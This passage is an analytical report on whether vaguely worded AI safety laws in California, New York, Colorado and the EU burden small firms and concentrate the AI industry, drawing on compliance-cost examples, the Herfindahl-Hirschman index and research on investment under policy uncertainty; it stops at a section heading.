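# Ambiguous AI Safety Rules, Industry Concentration and Risk

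## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require companies to look for dangers in the AI systems they build or sell, limit those dangers, and tell a public authority when something goes wrong. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted such rules since 2024. Parts of them are open-ended. For example, a company may have to manage every "material" risk without any official statement of how large a risk must be to count as material. Some founders and policy researchers argue that such rules favour large firms over small ones. If they do, the rules may also affect how dangerous powerful AI becomes, because that may depend on how many companies build it.

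The strongest form of the argument starts from the claim that working out what an unclear rule requires costs a company roughly the same whether it employs twenty people or twenty thousand. A large company already has lawyers and policy staff, and it can ask the regulator, wait for a test case, or pay the fine if it guesses wrong. A small company must buy advice or guess, and one wrong guess can put it out of business. Investors therefore wait or put their money elsewhere. The predicted result is that over some years fewer companies start, more close or sell to a bigger rival, and a handful of firms end up with most of the market, even if nobody intended this.

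People who make the argument blame different things. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, write that uncertainty and fixed compliance costs tend to weigh more on smaller firms, while larger ones can absorb costs, postpone investment or adapt with existing staff. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026) reports similar complaints from founders at a New York roundtable, though its sponsor, the American Innovators Network, lobbies for what it calls "little tech". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a harsher account, in which the platforms that call for regulation also help to shape it and so obtain rules that protect their position. This is regulatory capture, in which the firms are already large before the rules are written. Finding vague rules in a concentrated industry therefore does not show which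 caused the other.

### Five links

The argument has five steps: the rules are worded unclearly; the resulting costs differ by firm size; those costs change which firms enter, leave or merge; concentration rises; and risk changes as a result. Any one of these steps can be false while the others are true.

A phrase in a rule that looks ambiguous to an outsider may have a settled meaning in the industry, or the regulator may have published guidance that clarifies it. The rule may also apply only above a certain level of revenue, assets or computing power, in which case small firms may have nothing to interpret.

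A fixed compliance cost is a cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the firm. A $200,000 legal opinion, for example, is 4 percent of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue and 0.004 percent for one with $5 billion. The link between vague rules and concentration fails if the cost of vagueness grows with the firm. A large company has more products to check, more money to lose in court and more attention from regulators. A judgment-proof firm, meaning one with too few assets to pay the penalties it could owe, may carry on as before.

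Higher costs must then change what firms do. Their irreversible investments also matter here, meaning money they cannot recover after dropping a project, such as the computing bill for training a model. Vinals Musquera and Brennen note that delaying such investments can be rational when future conditions are uncertain. But the companies training the largest models have the largest such bills, so it is not obvious that delays would reduce the number of small firms first. And if legal costs are trivial compared with computing costs, perhaps no firms will leave the market.

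If some firms do leave, concentration rises only when their customers go to firms that are already large, and it rises very little when the departing firms had few customers.

The last question is how concentration affects risk, and even the direction of the effect is disputed. Developers in a race, a competition in which they gain from finishing first, have reason to spend less on safety, which suggests that having fewer developers would be safer. There are also arguments the other way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, and find that consolidation improves welfare in some environments but not all.

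A reader can accept that vague rules cost start-ups more but deny that they have made any market more concentrated, or accept every link up to and including concentration and welcome that concentration. A long chain of claims is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three.

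### Ambiguity and what people confuse with it

An ambiguous rule is a rule in force whose wording leaves open what a firm must do to comply. California's law on the most advanced models, for example, mixes open and exact wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The numbers are exact, but each developer must judge whether a chance of one in ten thousand is "material", at least until an official or a court disagrees.

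The usual framework comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) defines rules as laws whose content is set before people act, and standards as laws whose content is set only afterwards. "Report within 15 days" is a rule, and "report promptly" is a standard. In this report, an "ambiguous rule" means something close to Kaplow's standard, because the firm must act before it learns what the law required.

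A rule's strictness is how much it demands once its meaning is settled. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Both deadlines are clear, but New York's is stricter.

A rule is more complex the more distinctions it draws. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes a law with four levels of risk, nine prohibited practices and separate guidelines on what the prohibitions mean and what counts as an AI system. A company that reads all of it may still find a definite answer. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed a law is and when that detail is supplied as two features that can vary separately. The effects of complexity and vagueness are hard to tell apart,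 however, because reading a long law is also a fixed cost, so complexity can hurt small firms in much the same way as vagueness does, even when the law's meaning is clear.

In a patchwork, different jurisdictions impose different rules on the same product. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of a hiring tool that must satisfy California's record-keeping and bias-testing requirements, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent audits. Even if each of those rules were clear, complying with all of them would still be a burden. Much of what the founders told Axios was about this problem. Josh Schwartz, who runs the start-up Phaselaw, complained about the number of laws, saying that a company can hardly comply with every privacy law that applies to it.

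Policy uncertainty means not knowing which rules will apply in future, or when. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. A developer could fully understand California's law and still not know whether it would apply next year. The question was still open in December, when Klaassen, Klonick and Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

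*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2015) builds a well-known index of policy uncertainty from how often newspapers write about it. The index rises around tight presidential elections and budget fights. It does not track whether a particular rule is badly drafted, so it does not measure ambiguity, though it is easy to misread that way.

Delaying a rule does not make it clearer either. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that politicians presented as a simplification of the AI Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mostly gained time. If Raposo is right, the package postponed deadlines but left the law's requirements roughly the same.

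Vinals Musquera and Brennen use "regulatory uncertainty" for unclear rules, for doubt about how officials will apply and enforce them, and, later in the same article, for rules that keep changing. Grouping these together does little harm in a general warning to legislators, but it matters here because the remedies differ. Better drafting or official guidance would reduce ambiguity, while only a stable political settlement would reduce policy uncertainty. A legislature in a hurry to provide that settlement may pass a vague law.

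### The right comparison

Measuring the effect of ambiguity requires comparing a vague rule with a clear rule of equal strictness, and both with no rule. For example, a hypothetical start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue spends nothing on compliance when there is no rule, $200,000 under a clear rule, and $300,000 under a vague rule that demands the same conduct. Having a rule costs the start-up 4 percent of its revenue, and the vagueness costs another 2 percent. A researcher who compared only the years before and after the vague rule would measure a cost of 6 percent and might attribute all of it to vagueness, even though a clear rule would have caused two thirds of it.

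Nobody knows exactly how strict a vague rule is until someone in authority has interpreted it, so "equal strictness" is best read as meaning that the clear rule demands what the vague one would turn out to demand. If regulators come to accept 15 days as "prompt", then "promptly" and "within 15 days" are equally strict. The two rules may still lead to different behaviour. Under "promptly", a nervous start-up may drop everything else to report after two days, while a bold one may take a month and hope that regulators accept it. Vagueness can therefore raise or lower a small firm's costs, and the start-up in the example above could as easily have spent $100,000 under the vague rule.

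Real changes in the law seldom alter only the clarity of a rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments that followed brought the law into line with California's. Borrowing another state's text can change what a law requires as well as how clearly it is written, and a before-and-after study would measure the effects of both changes together.

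The no-rule baseline also includes a very vague legal duty. A company that no AI statute covers can still be sued for failing to take reasonable care.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which the Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page explains: square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. Five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent give

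900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

If the two smallest firms merge, the new firm has 25 percent of the market, and the index rises to 900 + 625 + 400 + 625 = 2,550. American competition authorities generally regard a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points there is likely to increase market power. This merger adds 300 points, so the presumption applies even though the merger combines the two weakest firms into a stronger challenger.

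The index weights firms by the square of their size, so it barely changes when very small ones disappear. If the fifth firm in the example instead had 9 percent of the market and ten start-ups had 0.1 percent each, the index would be about 2,231. If all ten start-ups then closed, the market would go from fifteen firms to five, but the index would rise only to 2,250 if their customers moved to the fifth firm, and to 2,292 if they all moved to the leader. Someone who counts companies and someone who calculates the HHI could therefore correctly describe that market in quite different ways.

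Both calculations also depend on what counts as the market. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, on mergers, uses shares within a "relevant market", and shares in AI chips, access to large models and hospital software would have little to do with each other. Market shares are an awkward proxy for risk because a laboratory training a very powerful model may have no customers yet and so add nothing to the index.

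### Who counts as the industry

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the AI industry into three layers: infrastructure (chips and data centres), foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run), and applications. Laws target different parts of this structure, and *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts them partly by which actor they target. Its design questions include how a measure affects the concentration of power. Three groups of companies matter most to the question of vague rules, and the answer may differ for each.

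Frontier developers train the most capable general models. California's law sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Training a model costs enormous sums before the first sale, while copying the finished model costs little. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) links this pattern to increasing returns to scale. Frontier development might therefore have few firms under any set of rules, or even without rules.

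Large and small developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone can download and run the model. Vague rules create a problem specific to these developers, because they cannot recall a model after release or monitor how people use it. If a rule requires "appropriate" precautions, they are left unsure how far they are responsible for copies that other people modify.

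Application developers build products on AI models, usually ones that other companies trained. Many are start-ups. A company can enter this market without paying for a training run, so legal bills take up a larger share of its early budget. A rule written for frontier developers may never apply to these companies directly, but it can still affect them through their suppliers' prices or terms of use. A vague rule on hiring software or medical advice, however, affects them first.

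## Which AI safety rules are ambiguous, and for whom

Most AI safety rules combine open-ended terms with exact numbers. The table shows both for the main American and European rules as of 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who must comply | Open words | Exact terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers using more than 10^26 training operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | "material" risk | Incident reports in 15 days; fines up to $1 million per violation |
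| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same limits as California | "material" risk, "reasonable belief" | Incident reports in 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | All makers of such models; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | "systemic risk", "adequate" security | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
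| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Firms of any size | "acceptable" risk, "sufficiently representative" data | Same fines, but the lower figure for small firms |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Firms of any size | "materially influence", "commercially reasonable" | Explanations in 30 days; records for three years; fines up to $20,000 per violation |
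| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Six signatory companies | controls working "as intended" | Four layers of control |

### Rules for the largest developers

California's SB 53 lets companies decide how much danger is too much. A developer above the revenue limit must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets no minimum level of safety, so most disputes would be about whether a company followed its own framework. This makes the word "material" in the law's definition of catastrophic risk less of a problem. Some vagueness remains. For example, the law bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

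Developers that cross the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They do not need a framework, and the law's fines apply only to larger developers.

New York's legislature first passed a much vaguer bill. The 2025 bill forbade developers to release a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so every release would have required a legal judgment. The amended law replaced that ban with duties close to California's. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about timing, because the 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer learns of it or has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has happened. A laboratory that receives thousands of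 automated alerts a day must decide when a suspicion becomes a reasonable belief. Illinois's law requires an independent audit every year, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

The EU's AI Act covers more model makers. Everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model's parameters under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act defines that as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a "significant impact" on the European market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. It presumes such a risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's figure, regardless of the company's revenue.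 A company above that threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Makers of models with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate" it and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, makes some of these requirements exact. Companies that sign it agree to examine four dangers in every such model: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines "without undue delay" as between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. But signatories still set their own criteria for "acceptable" risk, much as companies do under California's law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able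 to seek fines since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed other parts of the Act, expanded the Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is vaguer than any of these laws, but it has no legal force. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that is "deliberately light-touch". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of them. The internal team and the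 auditor must both establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". The accord does not specify what the controls must achieve, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a weak control works as intended. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a start-up has nothing to comply with. But the accord mentions that the companies' steps might later become "laws or regulations", and a small company could then have to follow a text that six large ones had signed.

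### Federal policy

In early December 2026 no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws. A bill to override them for three years was still a draft, and the Trump administration was opposing them by other means. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, mentions an executive order that challenges state AI laws, and EPIC, a privacy group, calls Colorado's law a "prime target" of the administration's campaign. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to delay complying with state laws.

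A separate federal measure is ambiguous because most companies cannot read it. In June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to powerful models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this in their release plans. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the framework covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a threshold that rises as more capable models are released.

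Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". If they are right, small laboratories could lose customers because a scheme is unclear, even if it imposes no duties on them.

The administration can also act without a new rule. In June it applied export controls to the Fable and Mythos models from Anthropic, one of the largest developers, and the company had to withdraw them from public access.

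### Rules that apply at any size

The EU's high-risk duties cover AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and AI built into regulated products. They apply to companies of every size. A provider must reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", train on data that is "sufficiently representative", and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for any of these. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, but their standards were not ready in time, which is partly why the Omnibus postponed the duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The Omnibus also simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized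 firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but simpler paperwork does not clarify what "acceptable" or "appropriate" means.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The original act required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it exempted many businesses that used AI and had fewer than 50 employees from its heavier duties. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a set of transparency, documentation and consumer-rights duties. The new law drops both the general duty of care and the relief for small firms. As with New York's amendments, a before-and-after study would not separate the effects of clearer wording, lighter duties and wider coverage.

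The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this to mean that the tool's output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. Even this definition is ambiguous to the state attorney general's office, which in August asked the public to comment on both a low and a high threshold for "non-de minimis", as 葉 reported.

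The office's October draft keeps a disputed presumption from earlier versions, that software influenced a decision if its output was "consistent with the outcome". The presumption applies, for example, when a recruiter reads fifty applications, picks five people, and then finds that the software had ranked the same five at the top. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. The objection is reasonable, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. In practice the draft mostly makes employers keep such evidence, which a company with a personnel department may already do.

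The draft's covering letter promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that it does not define these words or bind the office later. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, to adopt the rules that clarify the law's main consumer rights. When Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May, xAI's lawsuit could still have delayed that date, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave it in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

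Open-ended wording can also help a small firm. Colorado entitles a person who receives an adverse decision to a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank with a large lending department would struggle to argue that a review is unreasonable, while a landlord with six flats might succeed. A fixed rule, such as requiring everyone to provide a review within ten days, would be clearer but could cost the landlord more.

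California's similar regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests. Zweifel-Keegan gives these as revenue of roughly $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also applies to nonprofits.

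### A forty-person company

A hypothetical American company has 40 employees and €6 million in yearly revenue. It downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of its own data), and sells the result to employers in Denver and Munich as a tool that ranks job applicants.

The frontier laws do not apply to it. California's law covers only developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, and New York's has the same threshold.

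In Europe the company must find out whether fine-tuning has made it the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 10^24 operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^23. Eight chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second for a week, use

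8 × 10^15 × 604,800 ≈ 4.8 × 10^21,

which is about one seventieth of the limit. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the company is so far from the line that it hardly needs advice.

The company can also tell from the text of the AI Act that its product is high-risk, because the Act lists software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. The exception for tools that do not materially influence decisions does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants from their CVs is profiling. The company therefore has until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties. Some are easy to understand, such as appointing a representative in the EU and keeping technical documents for ten years.

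Colorado's law is just as clear about the company's role. A business that sells a tool for ranking applicants is a developer. The maker of the original model usually isn't treated as a developer of that tool, because the law excludes an earlier developer when an unrelated company changes the system's intended use. The 40-person company must give its customers a list of known limitations, instructions for use and, "to the extent known", a description of the training data.

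A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model will need a lawyer, and probably a statistician, to decide whether it has met the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" training data, but it is unclear how far the company must vouch for the data used to train the original model. The company can't count on the original maker for help, because the open-licence exemption excuses many makers from documenting their models for companies that build on them. The Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, which saves the cost of an outside inspector but leaves the company to decide alone what risk is "acceptable".

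Colorado's rules raise similar but smaller questions. Developers must tell customers about a "material update" within "a reasonable time". A company that retrains its model every month has to decide which changes are likely to "materially affect" the rankings.

Its contracts need checking as well. Colorado voids terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other, so a standard contract from another state might contain a promise that Colorado courts would not enforce.

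The penalties are easier to estimate. In Europe, the maximum fine for most high-risk violations is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. A small firm faces the lower of the two, which is €180,000 for a firm with €6 million in turnover. Colorado's limit of $20,000 applies separately to each consumer, so an employer of any size that failed to notify 100 rejected applicants could in principle owe $2 million. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if a correction is possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated.

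### Where the vaguest duties fall

The broadest terms, "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk", apply to the largest developers. California and New York exempt almost everyone else through computing and revenue limits, and the companies still covered largely write the tests they must pass. A start-up that builds on someone else's model doesn't have to interpret the terms in those laws. Vague wording in these laws is therefore very unlikely to be what keeps small companies out of frontier development. However, Europe's computing threshold ignores revenue, so it could cover a young laboratory with one large training run.

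The rules for application developers use narrower terms, such as "sufficiently representative" and "materially influence", but in Europe and Colorado they apply to companies of any size. A 40-person company can tell from the text that both sets of rules cover it, but must then pay for advice on how much they require. If ambiguity favours large firms, it is more likely to do so among companies that sell hiring, lending or medical software than among those that train the most powerful models.

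## How uncertain rules delay investment that cannot be undone

A company that doesn't know what a rule will require can pay for advice, guess, or delay spending until it finds out. Delay makes most sense when the spending is irreversible, like a year of engineers' work on a product that a strict rule could make unsellable. Economists call the value of waiting "option value". They have a clear theory of it and a good deal of evidence, but nearly all of the evidence concerns policy uncertainty rather than ambiguous rules.

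### The option to wait

Suppose that a company can build a product at a cost of 100. The product will be worth 160 if the rules turn out lenient and 70 if they turn out strict. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know which it is in a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is

0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 70 − 100 = 15.

If it waits, it builds only under lenient rules and makes 60. Under strict rules it builds nothing and loses nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth

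0.5 × 60 / 1.1 ≈ 27.

The company should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980; journal version 1983) gives the general rule that a company should invest only when delay would cost more than the chance that the investment proves a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, a one-half chance of losing 30 gives an expected loss of 15, or 13.6 in today's money. Delay costs only the interest on a profit of 15 that arrives a year late, about 1.4. Waiting is therefore worth 12.3 more than investing now.

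If delay costs more, building now can be the better choice. If the product would have earned 15 in the year the company waits, the value of waiting falls from 27 to 12, which is less than the value of building now.

Only bad news affects how much a company could lose by investing too early. If the product were worth 200 under lenient rules instead of 160, the possible loss would still be 30. If it were worth 40 under strict rules instead of 70, the possible loss would double. Bernanke shows that this holds even for investors who enjoy risk, because the reason to wait comes from avoiding regret, not from a dislike of risk. So a company deciding whether to wait should consider how bad the strict version of a rule could get, and pay much less attention to how good the lenient version might be.

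The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The product in the example would need an expected value of 200, but it has only 115. In some papers, uncertainty can instead encourage investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck cover these in a 1994 book that Baker and colleagues recommend as a review of the early theory.

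Bernanke adds a condition that is important for vague rules: uncertainty that will not shrink soon gives no reason to wait. If nobody will ever settle whether the rules in the example are lenient or strict, a company that waits a year will face the same gamble, with an expected profit of 15. That delayed profit is worth only 13.6 today, so the company should build now. If delay costs only interest in this example, waiting is more profitable when the chance of getting an answer within the year is above 10 percent. If delay also costs 5 in lost profit, the chance has to be above 47 percent.

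An ambiguous rule can make a product less valuable without delaying it if waiting is unlikely to clarify the rule. Colorado's rules on automated decisions are due by 1 January 2027, so a company about to redesign its hiring software in early December 2026 would lose little by waiting four weeks. A company waiting for the overdue European standards on high-risk systems does not know how long it will wait. In California, probably only a dispute would settle what "material" means, so a frontier developer there has little to gain by waiting. Regulators who promise guidance within a year may even delay some investment that would otherwise have gone ahead.

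### Who can afford to wait

An established company with other products keeps earning money while it waits for the rules to settle, so the option to wait is worth the full 27. If it has lobbyists or political connections, it may also learn early how officials intend to interpret the rule, which shortens the wait.

A company that has already built the product has spent the 100 and no longer has the option to wait. It will keep selling even under strict rules, because a product worth 70 is better than nothing. Uncertainty can therefore keep new suppliers out of a market while existing ones stay.

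A start-up with one product and no revenue has to pay salaries while it waits. If those come to 15 over the year, it does better to build now, and if its cash will run out in nine months, it can't wait twelve for an answer. The start-up may then invest sooner than the large company, contrary to what people who worry about small firms tend to expect. But it takes a risk that the large company avoids, because half the time it ends up with a product worth 70 that cost 100 and will then have trouble raising more money.

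Small companies can also make their spending easier to reverse. *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty*, which uses a Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 American manufacturing plants, finds that plants whose managers are more uncertain invest less but rent more of their equipment and employ more temporary workers. Similarly, a start-up that pays monthly for another company's model can stop paying if the rules become unfavorable, though it can't recover the time its engineers spent on the product.

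However, start-ups seldom invest their own money. Their investors and lenders can wait, since they can put the money elsewhere. If uncertainty harms start-ups, it probably does so mainly by leading these funders to wait.

Delaying investment need not change the structure of a market. Bernanke expects investment to pick up again once the uncertainty clears, and a start-up may simply enter in 2028 instead of 2027. Concentration rises permanently only if the delay leads to something lasting, such as the start-up closing or customers signing with an established supplier and staying there.

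### Measuring uncertainty by counting newspaper articles

Testing any of this requires measuring policy uncertainty. Baker and colleagues searched ten American newspapers for articles with at least one term from each of three groups: "economic" or "economy"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House". For each paper, they divided the monthly count by the total number of articles published that month. They then rescaled the results so that no paper would dominate, averaged them across papers, and set the average for 1985 to 2009 at 100.

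They then spent two years auditing the index. Students at the University of Chicago, using a 65-page guide, read 12,009 articles and judged whether each discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The researchers tested about 32,000 combinations of policy words against the students' judgments and kept the one that made the fewest errors. The quarterly index based on the students' judgments has a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's. The five most Republican newspapers and the five most Democratic ones give nearly the same index, with a correlation of 0.92, so political slant is not a serious problem. The index's correlation with the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing, is only 0.58, which suggests that the index measures more than general nervousness.

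The keywords are still crude. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, trained language models on the students' judgments. The keywords found 45 percent of the articles that the students had marked, and the best model found 82 percent. This is consistent with the high correlation in the audit, because a count that misses a fairly steady share of articles can still rise and fall at the right times. But share prices tend to fall when the original index of policy uncertainty rises, and not when Hartley's indices do. The difference comes partly from articles at the edge of the definition, where economic policy overlaps with war and geopolitics. Hartley tested share prices and not investment, but the main studies of investment use the same keyword counts.

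For studying AI rules, the index's content is a bigger problem than its accuracy. Only about 17 percent of its articles contain words from the regulation group, compared with 46 percent for taxes and government spending. Of the articles the students marked, 68 percent discuss which policies the government will adopt or when, and 47 percent discuss the economic effects of policies (some do both). An article about an unclear rule already in force could count only in the second group, and only if it mentioned the economy.

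Xie (2022), in *Comparing Regulatory Uncertainty with Other Policy Uncertainty Measures*, compares the index with two alternatives. Hassan and colleagues count how often political phrases occur within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym in transcripts of companies' quarterly earnings calls with investors. This gives a figure for each company, which newspaper-based measures can't, but it leaves out start-ups that hold no such calls. Averaged over companies, their measure has a correlation of about 0.82 with the Baker index.

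Sinclair and Xie try to isolate uncertainty about regulation. They extracted phrases such as "clean water act" from the titles of federal rules and searched for them in newspaper passages about regulation. Their index is the share of words in those passages that express uncertainty. It responds to compliance problems, investigations and lawsuits as well as to new rules, so it comes closer to measuring ambiguity than the others. Its correlation with the Baker index is only 0.34. It barely moved during the Gulf wars and the 2011 dispute over the debt ceiling, but jumped in early 2010, around the time of Obamacare and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

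### How much investment falls

Xie ran all of these measures through the same statistical model of the American economy. After a jump in the Baker index, output and employment fall and stay down for about 18 months. They also fall sharply after a jump in the measure from company calls. After a jump in the Sinclair and Xie index, which is specifically about regulation, the falls are brief, and with data up to 2019 they are not statistically significant. This weakens the claim that unclear regulation in general slows investment. It is weaker evidence about a particular industry, because a rule on hiring software could stop every investment in hiring software without noticeably changing national output.

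*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016; summarized in Szudejko, 2016) compares the quarterly investment of 10,278 American companies from 1987 to 2013 with an earlier version of the Baker index, which combined the newspaper counts with expiring tax provisions and disagreement among economic forecasters. When the index doubles, investment rates fall proportionally by about 8.7 percent on average. A company that would otherwise invest 4.2 percent of its capital in a quarter, the median rate in the data of Baker and colleagues, would invest about 3.8 percent.

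During the financial crisis, the policy uncertainty index nearly tripled and investment fell by 32 percent. In Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), Gulen attributes almost a third of that fall to policy uncertainty. The effect gets worse for four or five quarters and can last for eight. Companies then catch up on the investment they postponed, but this takes two to three years, and a start-up can easily run out of money in that time.

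Gulen and Ion also found a much stronger effect on companies whose investments are hard to reverse and on companies that depend on government spending. The theory predicts the result for irreversible investment, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the index is the same for every company at any given time and tends to be high when the economy is doing badly. A recession could produce the same pattern if it hit companies with expensive, specialised equipment hardest.

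Baker and colleagues deal with this by comparing companies at the same moment. A budget fight should worry companies that sell a lot to the federal government more than those that sell nothing to it. From 2006 to 2012 the index rose by 135 percent. For a company that sells a quarter of its output to the government, they estimate that a rise of that size lowers the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median. They are cautious about claiming cause and effect, since governments also change policy in response to the economy.

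Their results for particular sectors are more relevant to AI, because health care companies and banks worry about regulation as well as government money. Their estimates imply that when newspaper coverage of uncertain health care policy doubles, investment rates at health care companies fall by about 0.8 percentage points, a fifth of the median. When coverage of uncertain financial regulation doubles, investment rates at financial companies fall by about 0.14 percentage points. Both effects are statistically significant. Banks sell very little to the government, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the effect of uncertain regulation alone, at least among publicly traded companies. But banks also invest little in equipment, so the effect might be larger for a company that has to train a model.

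### Small firms, start-ups and mergers

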